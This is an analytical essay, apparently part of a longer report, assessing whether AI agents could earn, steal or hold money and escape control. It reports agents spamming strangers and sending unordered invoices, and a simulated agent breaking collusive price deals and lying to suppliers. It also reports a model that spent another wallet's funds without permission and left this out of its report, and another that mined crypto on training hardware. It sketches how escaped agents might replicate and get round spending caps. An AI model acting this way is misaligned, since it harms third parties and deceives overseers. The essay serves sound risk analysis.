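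The sceptic's assumption that an AI could not lie to its makers, because they would be able to inspect its workings, is now less plausible. Researchers can only partly interpret the billions of numbers that make up today's language models, and an escaped copy may have nobody watching it.

The arithmetic of such a plan looks discouraging. If each of the five stages has a 70 percent chance of success, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

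0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17 percent. The 70 percent is invented, and the result also depends heavily on assumptions that the multiplication hides.

| Assumption | Chance that at least one attempt gets through all five stages |
|---|---|
| One try at each stage | 17% |
| A second try at any stage that fails | 62% |
| A second try, but one failure in three ends the whole attempt | 42% |
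| One try, with skill shared across the stages | 40% |
| Ten independent attempts at the whole plan | 84% |
| Ten attempts by copies with the same skill | 58% |

A second try at each stage raises the chance of passing it from 70 to 91 percent, and the chance of passing all five from about 17 to 62 percent. But a failed attempt to open a bank account, unlike a wrong password guess on one's own machine, may lead the bank to freeze the money, warn other banks or call the police. The table's third row allows for this.

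Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the stages are independent, but an agent good enough to fool a bank is probably good at hiring people too. Suppose half of all possible agents pass each stage 95 percent of the time, and the other half only 45 percent. The average is still 70 percent, but the chance of passing all five stages more than doubles, because nearly all the successes come from the strong agents. However, this correlation makes parallel attempts less useful, because ten copies of a weak model will mostly fail at the same stages.

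An agent must keep avoiding shutdown for as long as its plan takes, so the risk accumulates. An operation that faces a 5 percent risk of shutdown every month has a 54 percent chance of lasting a year and about a 5 percent chance of lasting five. Backup copies would help the agent survive, but they would not recover a factory or a bank account that the authorities had seized. The accumulated risk is therefore a much greater problem for plans that need visible property for years than for a quick theft or a small web business.

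An estimate made by multiplying conditions depends on how the conditions were chosen. At about the time of that exchange, a doctoral student in computer science multiplied five conditions to estimate the chance that badly designed AI would wipe out humanity, and got 0.00045. He had given the AI a 90 percent chance of finding spare computing power on the internet, so the low result came almost entirely from his other conditions, such as whether the AI had harmful goals and whether it faced rivals of similar ability. He then raised the figure to about 0.001 to account for other possible scenarios. He also wondered whether he had found so many reasons to lower the risk because he had been looking for them.

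### A position between the two

Even if much of the sceptical case is right, internet access may be enough for an agent to survive and earn a modest income. On this middle view, an agent reaches strategic scale only with willing human partners or in an economy that AI already runs.

Small operations need fewer things to go right than large ones. A freelancer who takes payment in cryptocurrency and spends it on servers might have only two hurdles to clear. If the chance of clearing each is 70 percent, the chance of clearing both is about half. With ten hurdles, it falls below 3 percent. A small operation also owns little that the authorities can easily seize, while a growing one needs a legal owner for its buildings and contracts.

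A willing partner can be that owner, and a partner who expects to gain from the agent's success has a reason to hide the agent or defend it in court. An economy run by AI would also remove the obstacle. If software already chose suppliers, approved loans and managed warehouses with little supervision, an agent would have far fewer people to deceive or persuade. Karnofsky's second workforce would be most dangerous in such an economy.

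The middle position is weak because an agent might be able to find willing partners online. If someone supplies the partner at the beginning, the agent is sponsored, and its success shows little about internet access alone. If an agent starts without a partner and recruits a reliable one for a few thousand dollars, internet access was enough. The position is therefore informative only if such partners are scarce or tend to betray the agent. It would count strongly against the position if an unsponsored agent held property worth hundreds of millions of dollars for years through people who never knew they were working for an AI. Repeated failures by capable agents to cover even their own running costs would also count strongly against it.

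### Where the two sides part

1. **Online earnings.** An agent can clearly do some work that people pay for. The disagreement is over whether it can earn more than it costs to run once many other sellers have access to similar models, and whether it can do so without accounts that someone else has opened.

2. **Cryptocurrency.** Gifts, trading and theft might give an agent starting capital without a bank. Sceptics doubt that many agents would obtain large sums this way, or keep them once investigators began to follow the coins.

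3. **Legal ownership.** If an agent can hold and spend serious money through shell companies, false papers or front men, the line between capability and power gives little protection. If it needs an honest owner, that owner can take everything.

4. **Hired hands.** Proponents think money will get people to do whatever requires a body. It is less clear how reliably people carry out the instructions of a client they never meet, and whether they stay loyal when the work becomes suspicious or dangerous.

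5. **Influence.** Ceglowski's cat cannot be argued into its carrier, but voters, officials and executives might be easier to move. An agent would need to change what institutions do, which is harder than winning over one person in a conversation.

6. **Compute and growth.** A few hidden copies might rent or steal enough hardware to run more copies and reinvest what those earn. The two sides disagree about how long such growth could continue before customers ran out or the owners of the machines noticed.

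7. **The physical world.** Money can buy a share in a factory in seconds, but building a new one takes years. Kelly's argument applies most strongly at this point, and it matters most for an agent that wants to stop depending on people altogether.

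## Earning money through online business and remote work

Whether an AI system can earn money online is the easiest of these disputes to test, because anyone can give an agent a bank account and watch the balance. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that seven agents tried to make money for three days and made no sales.

### Seven agents with $300 each

Each agent ran on a different leading model and had 72 hours, unrestricted use of a Mac mini, $300 in a checking account, an email address, a Stripe account, and browsing tools meant to get past captchas. The company had arranged the accounts, so these were sponsored agents.

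Together the agents sent 2,797 emails and bought advertisements that appeared 76 times. The company counted 11 real visitors to their sites, none of whom became a user. The only income was $5 that the agent running on xAI's Grok 4.5 paid itself. The combined bank balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20. According to etailment, a German trade publication, the models cost another $2,833.35 to run, or about $135 per agent per day. An agent selling a $49 service would have needed nine sales in three days to cover its model costs.

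The agents had little trouble making something to sell. The one running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up CodeProbe, a service that checks public software projects for problems, and emailed free reports to the projects' owners. One developer publicly recommended the service in exchange for a free audit. When the agent reached its email provider's sending limit, it bought a subscription to another provider, Mailjet, and sent 113 more messages before Mailjet temporarily blocked the account. It then used Stripe, which emails invoices to customers, to send strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. In its logged reasoning, the agent described this as "a legitimate workaround for delivery".

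The Grok agent offered to rewrite résumés. It collected job seekers' addresses from Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where one recipient complained of getting about three emails a day. When it reached its own email limit, it also began sending Stripe invoices, totaling $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and voided every invoice. Any payment would hardly have counted as lawful earnings.

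The agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair a business's landing page within 48 hours. It sent 20 messages and got no reply. According to etailment, it also spent $58 on advertising, which brought 48 visitors and one unpaid $19 order. The company counted fewer visitors than that for all seven agents combined, perhaps because it left out automated traffic. The agent running on Meta's Muse 1.2 used a free trial to order 6,000 fake page views from a seller of bot traffic.

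With so few visitors, the test reveals little about whether anyone wanted the products. Suppose 2 percent of the people who visit a decent small web shop buy something. The chance of at least one sale from 11 visitors would then be

1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20,

so even a decent shop would probably have sold nothing. The emails are stronger evidence. If each had had a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a sale, the agents would have had about a 94 percent chance of making at least one, although many of the emails went to the same people.

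The agents had the means to sell, at least on a small scale, but lacked the skill to find buyers. Email providers' blocks also hindered them, as they hinder human spammers. Three days is a short time to start a business, but almost every agent chose to sleep for most of it, Muse for more than 40 hours without a break. The company ran each model only once and gave no human the same task. Many people with $300 and no reputation would also earn nothing in three days, so the test cannot show how much worse the agents were than people.

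### One day with a working app

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an earlier experiment in which an agent managed GutCheck, a simple iPhone app that already had 61 users, for 24 hours. The agent had $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card, and was told to grow the business as much as possible. By the end, the app had 66 users and no new revenue.

The agent's funds had fallen by $99.50, which it spent on TestFi, a service that supplies people to try out apps, for a campaign that rewarded testers for buying its app. The company puts the whole loss at $447, presumably including the cost of running the model. In the last 12 hours, the agent changed the app's price six times and ended by giving the app away.

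Lack of access explains more of this failure than of the later one. The agent could not post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. It even had trouble paying TestFi. The bank's card-issuing system was broken, which the experimenters had not noticed beforehand. The virtual card session had expired, and the agent logged back in with the wrong email address and found an empty wallet. It then tried a bank transfer through Stripe, but nobody had given it the required bank login.

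The agent was responsible for the wrong address and for failing to notice that Chrome had used up the computer's memory, which froze its work for three hours.

The agent got past one obstacle by asking a person for help. It wanted to advertise the app on the forum of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, but a check for automated visitors blocked it. It emailed the group's founder, Jeffrey Roberts, who agreed to post the message himself. Roberts acted as an unpaid human intermediary, but this is only one case.

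### A shop in an office

Only one of the live experiments described here has produced anything like a sustained profit. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, to put its model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the agent Claudius.

The first version of Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in mid-2025, with a web search tool and control over prices. Its instructions, partly reproduced in Willison's *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. It also claimed for a time to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", but expected better tools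 and models to fix most of its mistakes.

The second version did much better. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius now ran on newer models and could always see what it had paid for its stock. It could compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer.

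A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. In one message, it announced a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, when the shop had taken in $2,649.20, and misstated the remaining amount by $63.55.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, and its employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from better models.

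The agents did part of the work that produced the profit. They chose products, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, and one of them designed T-shirts and stress balls. People approved the purchases, delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. They also corrected the agents' mistakes. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

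The sponsor had also solved the problem that the seven online agents could not, because the customers worked in the building. Anthropic does not report what the models cost to run or how many hours people worked, so it is unclear whether the shop covered its own costs. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a slightly more independent arrangement, in which agents ran vending machines at several AI companies and Andon Labs might restock the machines for a fee.

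Even if Claudius had met its target every quarter, its revenue would have been $60,000 a year. Reaching the bottom of firm scale would take about 170 such businesses.

### A year in a simulated market

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, which allows longer and repeated runs. *Vending-Bench 2*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test in which an agent runs an imaginary vending machine for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Its score is the average over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, and its sales depend on the price, the weather and the time of year.

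In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines on the same simulated street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. If it also started with $500, that is about a 22-fold increase in a year.

The winner's methods weaken the result as evidence that an AI system can earn money lawfully. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), Claude Opus 5 agreed to minimum prices with its rivals and then secretly undercut them, breaking 11 agreements. It also lied to suppliers. In a real American market, the price-fixing agreements themselves would have been illegal.

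The simulation also leaves out the hardest parts of the live experiments. The program supplies the customers, so the agent does not have to persuade strangers to visit an unknown website. It needs no identity documents, and the recipients of its emails cannot complain publicly. A good score shows that a model can keep a small business going for a long time once somebody has provided the machine, the location and the customers.

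A stronger model does not always earn more in this test. Claude Fable 5.2, released in late 2026, did poorly. Andon Labs, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, said the model recognised the simulation and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed orders too small to earn bulk discounts, paid 40 percent more for its goods and had trouble with memory. The caution may have been a response to being tested, so the result is weak evidence about how the model would run a real shop, though testing is less likely to explain its poor negotiating and memory.

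### Freelance projects

Freelance work avoids part of the problem of finding customers, because clients advertise what they want. The main test of whether agents can do such work is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* says that the researchers collected 240 completed projects from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote jobs. The projects include animations, floor plans, data analysis and sound effects. The median project cost $200 and took a person 11.5 hours, while the averages were $632.60 and 28.9 hours.

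An agent receives the client's instructions and files and produces its own version of the work. Three human experts then compare it with what the freelancer delivered. The agent passes if a majority think its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

When the test appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026 the record was 15.8 percent. By 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised it to 41.3 percent, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3 percent.

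The rise reflects changes to the tests as well as better models. In the original tests, agents could spend up to $30 on each project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the July tests raised this limit to $50, or $150 for the more expensive Claude Fable 5, and gave the agents more than 30 professional applications. The July tests also added a second agent, which criticised the work until it met that agent's standard or the money ran out. A business could do all of this too, so the higher scores are still relevant to what agents could earn.

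The latest score matters because an agent paid only for work that passes can expect to earn roughly the pass rate multiplied by the price for each project it attempts.

| Model | Pass rate | Expected income at the average price ($632.60) | Expected income at the median price ($200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | $16 | $5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $261 | $83 |

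With a budget of up to $150 per project, Claude Fable 5 could easily have lost money. On the same budget, Claude Fable 5.2 would make a profit at the average project price but not at the median. The calculation assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. This may be roughly right, since the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer.

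It also assumes that the agent gets every job it wants and that its failures have no consequences. A freelancer who disappointed nearly six clients in ten would soon have terrible reviews. An agent could avoid this by delivering only its good work, but it would have to know which work was good. The automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built to replace the human experts passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3 percent.

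The test omits jobs that require contact with the client, and the agents never have to win a contract or respond when a client changes their mind. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that such self-contained tasks cannot show that AI could take over a whole profession. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

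### A shrinking market for small jobs

Clients can now use AI to do for themselves the jobs that agents do best. Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). The median project in the Remote Labor Index falls well within that range. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 percent for the whole market. This is bad for new sellers, human or AI, because freelancers without a reputation build one by doing small jobs.

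Freelancers also face pressure to lower their prices. In PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 28.7 percent of digital freelancers said that clients had asked them to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. Huxiu reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent in a year, but the average income from each fell by 13 percent. Tegmark predicted this effect for his Prometheus if rivals had similar software.

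Some demand is moving to larger jobs. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. But clients ask for expert-level experience in nearly half of the AI-related IT and networking projects that Huxiu describes, which a new account cannot show.

The market is still big enough for a very capable agent to earn a great deal. At the average price in the Remote Labor Index, earning $10 million a year would take about 15,800 accepted projects, or 43 a day. A data company counted more than 2.2 million projects on Upwork in 2025, so the agent would need less than 1 percent of them. Copies of the agent could do that much work, but it would be harder for them to win the contracts without revealing to Upwork that thousands of jobs were going to the same seller.

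### Why the agents did not find customers

*AI Startup Race Week 2 Results*, a post on the forum Indie Hackers, describes a longer and less formal contest. Seven coding agents tried to build profitable companies on a budget of $100, with a person to handle distribution. After two weeks, they had built seven working products that could take payments, but they had no customers.

This result makes it less likely that the three-day limit or the blocked emails fully explain why the Bottleneck Labs agents failed. It also suggests that the difficulty is not unique to AI, since a person was helping to promote the products. A new business usually depends on contacts, a reputation or advertising money, and these agents had almost none of these.

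The experiments differ most in who supplied the demand.

| Experiment | Who supplied the demand | Result | Main thing lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven agents, 72 hours | Nobody | No real revenue | Skill at finding buyers; time and reputation |
| GutCheck, 24 hours | Nobody, beyond 61 existing users | No new revenue | Working payment and advertising accounts; time |
| Startup race, first two weeks | A person handled distribution | No revenue | Customers, for reasons that are unclear |
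| Project Vend, second version | The sponsor's employees | Few loss-making weeks | Hands and sound judgment, which people supplied |
| Vending-Bench competition | The simulation | $11,182 average balance for the winner | Nothing essential, since the simulation provided it |
| Remote Labor Index | The test's designers | 41.3 percent of projects passed | Skill on the remaining projects |

Agents did best when someone else had supplied the demand for their work. An agent cannot quickly acquire a reputation that takes years of satisfied customers to build, but it could build one slowly by doing small jobs well if it had enough time and money to keep running. None of these experiments gave an agent several months to find its own customers or compared it with a person who started with the same resources.

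### What better models would change

Results from one generation of models have become outdated quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in little over a year, and the Center for AI Safety, as quoted by Welingelichte Kringen, says it doubles every three months. That cannot continue for long, since fewer than two doublings would take it past 100 percent. Within months, Claudius went from losing money to rarely having a bad week. Developers have also released stronger models since the 72-hour experiment, and these might spend less time idle and offer something people want to buy.

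A better model would help an agent least where the agent lacked an account or a reputation, although the agent might be better at persuading somebody to lend it one. The agent would also have to compete with other people using the same model. A software project's owner who might have paid CodeProbe $49 for an audit could instead ask that model to check the code for problems.

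## Cryptocurrency as income: gifts, trading and theft

The agents in the business experiments relied on their sponsors for accounts to receive money, and most still found no customers. Cryptocurrency lets an agent receive money without a bank, and people have obtained large amounts of it without selling anything to a customer. Cryptocurrency is therefore central to the argument that internet access is enough.

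### Money that needs only a key

A blockchain is a record of payments that many computers maintain together. To send coins, the holder signs a message with a secret key, and the computers check the signature and add the payment to the record. They do not check whether the signer is a person. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), points out that nobody can reverse a payment. A program can also hold coins. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that keep their own balance and send it elsewhere when a user calls the right function.

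*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) draws on these features to argue that AI agents could support themselves. An agent can't identify itself to a bank as a natural person, so the paper expects it to pay for its operations directly in cryptocurrency, which some sellers of AI models and cloud computing already accept. The network's rules give nobody a way to disable the agent's wallet. The paper calls self-supporting agents an "emerging possibility" because their parts already exist and only need to be combined.

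The money is less secure than this suggests. Agents mostly pay each other in stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of the dollar. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, which issue the two main stablecoins, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions require it. An agent could hold bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it, but then the value of its savings would rise and fall with bitcoin's price.

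A wallet also doesn't protect the computer the agent runs on. Allen and colleagues reject the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. It lets the agent pay without a person approving each transaction, but the operator can still switch off the server. They add that ordinary financial systems can offer the same automation. Cryptocurrency therefore gives a sponsored agent little that a bank account could not, but an unsponsored agent would otherwise have no way to hold money.

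But a new wallet is empty, and on networks such as Ethereum, every transaction requires a fee in the network's own currency. An agent that starts with only a key therefore cannot make transactions until it gets coins from someone else.

### A gift to a chatbot

In 2024, Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey, attracted a large gift just by posting on social media. According to the journalist Burt Helm, the bot had only a few dozen followers on X until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began to chat with it. On 9 July, Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address that the bot's account had posted (Protos, *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, 2024). This would have paid the model costs of one of Bottleneck Labs' agents for a year.

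That October, Truth Terminal endorsed a newly created token called GOAT. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, attribute the token to an anonymous developer and put its value at $300 million by 22 October. Some traders believed that the AI had created it. Ayrey denied any part in the launch, and Andreessen said he owned none of the token.

Ayrey, Truth Terminal's sponsor, controlled its money throughout. He told DL News that he created the bitcoin wallet and ran the X account, where he watched the bot's posts in case he had to stop a racist one. IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia of cryptocurrency, says that the bot could only produce text and memes and had no means of trading. It quotes Ayrey as saying that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity.

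The story still shows that text alone can bring in enough money to keep an agent running. It is weaker evidence about an agent with no sponsor, because Andreessen described the money as a research grant to the bot "and its creator", a person he could identify. Truth Terminal was also a novelty, and later chatbots that ask for bitcoin would probably get less attention.

Many people have since tried to profit from the same idea. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* summarises a study of more than 1,900 projects that sold tokens linked to AI agents. The tokens were valued at over $3 billion in total, but most of the platforms showed no clear evidence that an AI was trading on its own. This suggests that speculators will buy such tokens whether or not the agent does anything. Token holders lost $191.7 million overall, while the top 1 percent took 81.4 percent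 of the gains.

### Why $300 million of tokens is not $300 million

A token's valuation is the price of the latest sale multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* estimated that Ayrey's wallet and the bot's wallet together held about 0.3 percent of the GOAT supply, all of it received as gifts. At GOAT's October valuation of $300 million, that share was worth about $900,000 on paper.

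Selling it would have brought in less. Many small tokens trade through a pool, a program that holds a stock of the token and a stock of money and sets the price so that the two quantities multiplied together stay constant. If the pool holds *D* dollars and someone sells tokens with a paper value of *V*, the seller receives, before fees,

*D* × *V* ÷ (*D* + *V*).

However many tokens the seller has, the proceeds never reach *D*. The table shows what happens in an invented pool that holds $1 million.

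| Paper value of tokens sold | Cash received | Price afterwards, as a share of the old price |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $9,901 | 98% |
| $900,000 | about $474,000 | 28% |
| $300 million | about $997,000 | 0.001% |

A real token may trade in several places, and a patient seller can wait for new buyers. But if an agent's own posts support the price, other holders may rush to sell when they see sales from its wallet, which are public on the blockchain. The agent could probably sell a small holding to pay for servers or workers, but not one that makes up much of the market.

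### Trading contests

A trader does not need to find customers or build a reputation, since an exchange matches buyers and sellers automatically. In a contest called Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 tested whether language models could make money by trading. It gave each model $10,000 to trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid, with only numerical data and no human intervention, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. The first season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances.

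| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together, the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. Reported figures vary slightly, and Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62 percent.

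If Qwen had kept up its pace, it would have turned $10,000 into $10 million in about 19 months, but a single contest cannot show whether it had any skill. The six returns had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 34 percentage points. If six equally skilled traders had returns that scattered, the best would typically finish about 44 points above the average by luck alone. Qwen's lead over the average was not much larger, at 52 points.

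A long record would be needed to detect even a substantial advantage. The number of contests required to be reasonably confident that a trader's average profit is real is roughly

(2 × noise ÷ edge)²,

where the edge is the trader's true average return per contest and the noise is the standard deviation of its returns. With an edge of 5 points and noise of 34, the answer is about 185 contests, or nearly nine years of 17-day seasons. Smaller bets would not help, because they reduce the edge and the noise together. Making many unrelated bets at once would help, but running many copies of one model would not if they all made the same trades.

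Later results were mixed. A then-unreleased version of Grok won the next season, which ended in December 2025. According to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*, it gained 12 percent on average and made money in all four of the season's competitions. If each competition were a coin toss, a given model would have a one-in-16 chance of making money in all four, and there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of six models did so. In a separate test with live currency trading, described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, Qwen again did best, gaining 9.9 percent. DeepSeek, which had come second in the first Alpha Arena, did worst, losing 15.1 percent. Models that traded more often or took bigger risks did not reliably earn more.

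Qwen's two wins are weak evidence of some skill, but the contests provide no good evidence that a language model can support itself by trading. The organisers of Alpha Arena also supplied the starting money, and an agent that lost half of its only $10,000 in a fortnight might not be able to pay for another month of servers. A more skilled model would face another limit as its fund grew, because large orders push prices against the trader, as they do in a token pool.

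### Theft on a very large scale

In February 2025, thieves stole $1.4 billion over a network in a single attack on Bybit, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges. Fortune (2025) calls it the biggest cryptocurrency hack in history. The amount stolen exceeds the top of the range for a year's income at firm scale.

The analysis company Chainalysis puts the total stolen in 2025 at more than $3.4 billion, according to Yellow's *Chainalysis*, while TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* counts $2.87 billion across nearly 150 hacks. Losses fell in the first half of 2026, when no single theft came close to the size of Bybit's. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) compares several counts for those six months, ranging from $935.3 million to just over $1 billion.

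Investigators say hackers working for North Korea stole most of this money. The FBI blamed the country for the Bybit theft, and Chainalysis links it to at least $2.02 billion of the 2025 losses. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) attributes about $643 million of the losses in the first half of 2026 to North Korea, or 66 percent of the total. Nearly all of that came from two thefts in April, of about $285 million and $292 million.

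The thieves did not need to be physically present at a vault, but they had much more than internet access. A state can pay a team for years before the team steals anything, and can shelter it from foreign police afterwards. The state also has people to help turn the coins into bank money, which can involve organised crime and cash, according to RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026). An AI agent without a sponsor would lack this protection, although it could not be arrested and might have copies elsewhere.

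Smaller thefts may be a better guide to what an agent could do alone. Immunefi, a security company cited by The Block, counted 207 incidents in the first half of 2026, with losses of about $972 million. If that total includes the two April thefts, the other 205 incidents averaged about $1.9 million, enough to pay for one of Bottleneck Labs' agents for nearly forty years. But the average covers only successful attacks, and a few large ones probably raise it well above the typical loss.

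Theft at current rates would also not be enough to reach strategic scale, though it could pay for an attempt. An agent that took all the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025 would have had $3.4 billion, which is far short of that level.

Tests suggest models have some of the necessary skill. In an evaluation that Anthropic published in December 2025, agents searched 2,849 new smart contracts and found flaws in two, from which they took a simulated $3,694. AnChain.AI's *Anthropic Can Now Crack Smart Contracts* puts the cost of the search with GPT-5 at $3,476, which leaves a profit of about $218. According to Harvey's *OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet… on Purpose* (2026), a later OpenAI model successfully attacked vulnerable contracts 72 percent of the time.

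### A model that spent someone else's test currency

An agent that can steal might still refuse to, but in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its research models had used another account's funds without permission. On 26 June, during internal training, the model was working on a prototype of a cryptocurrency trading app. Its task included publishing smart contracts on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose currency has no value outside testing. Publishing them required a fee in that currency. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from any account it might find.

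The model first tried to get free test currency from services that give it to developers. When that failed, it checked 362 wallets whose keys anyone could derive from public information, and used one of them to pay the fee. In its reasoning log, it considered whether it had permission. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), it decided that the spending was "acceptable" because the key was public and the currency had no real-world value. It then reported that the task was complete without mentioning whose funds it had used. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs.

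The incident is a small example of what Omohundro predicted. Nobody had told the model to acquire money, but it needed some to finish its task and took what it could find. OpenAI concluded that a model can replace the account holder's permission with its own judgment about likely harm. The omission from the final report also matters, because an operator cannot stop spending it does not know about.

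It is much harder to say what the model would have done with real money. Its stated reasons depended on the coins being worthless and, in its view, abandoned, so it might have left a valuable wallet alone. As Thorstad points out, an agent can want something without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it.

The case provides no evidence about scale. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* notes that the model did not transfer any currency to another wallet and only ran up network fees. The model did not have to defeat any real security or hide from an owner who wanted the money back. The three months that passed before anyone noticed are a poor guide to how long a valuable theft would stay hidden. The case also does not show how common such behaviour is, and OpenAI had said that earlier disclosures were not meant to indicate frequency.

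Another experimental agent, called ROME, mined cryptocurrency, which means earning coins by doing calculations for a blockchain. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that it did this without instructions or authorisation, using processors meant for its own training. Its operators were in effect paying for the coins. An agent that had to rent its own processors would gain from mining only if the coins were worth more than the rent.

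### The warning about unstoppable agents

The IC3 survey considers what could happen if an agent with a wallet also escaped human control. More than two dozen researchers contributed, including two from the University of Bern, which announced the survey in June (University of Bern, 2026). The survey uses "unstoppable autonomous agents" to mean agents that nobody can shut down and that may also have cryptocurrency, social media accounts and other tools. Someone might release such an agent on purpose, or an agent built for an ordinary service might escape and copy itself.

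Allen and colleagues argue that such an agent could do serious harm before anyone responded. The operator of an ordinary platform can suspend an account or reverse a fraudulent payment, but blockchain payments are final, and the agent may have no known owner. They suggest building limits into the system, such as spending caps and automatic switches that suspend an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast. These would work well for sponsored agents, whose owners can insist on them. An agent that had already escaped could create a new wallet without such limits, though it could move its money there only as fast as the old limits allowed.

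The word "unstoppable" is the weak point in the warning, since the survey itself says that a wallet does not keep an agent's servers running. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that an agent could use its income to set up copies that would survive if someone shut down the original. To do this, the agent would have to rent computers and install itself on them without help.

Allen and colleagues concede that models could not yet do this. They cite experiments in which models made working copies of themselves on the same machine, but say that copying onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach", a statement still present in an August 2026 revision. In the tests they cite, models could complete many of the separate steps, such as starting a rented server, but not the whole process. The models had particular trouble with identity checks.

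## Bank accounts, identity checks and legal ownership

An AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can buy from anyone who accepts cryptocurrency, but large deals usually also require someone who is legally responsible for paying. A landlord or a supplier of heavy machinery, for example, wants to know who will owe the payments next year and whom to sue if they stop.

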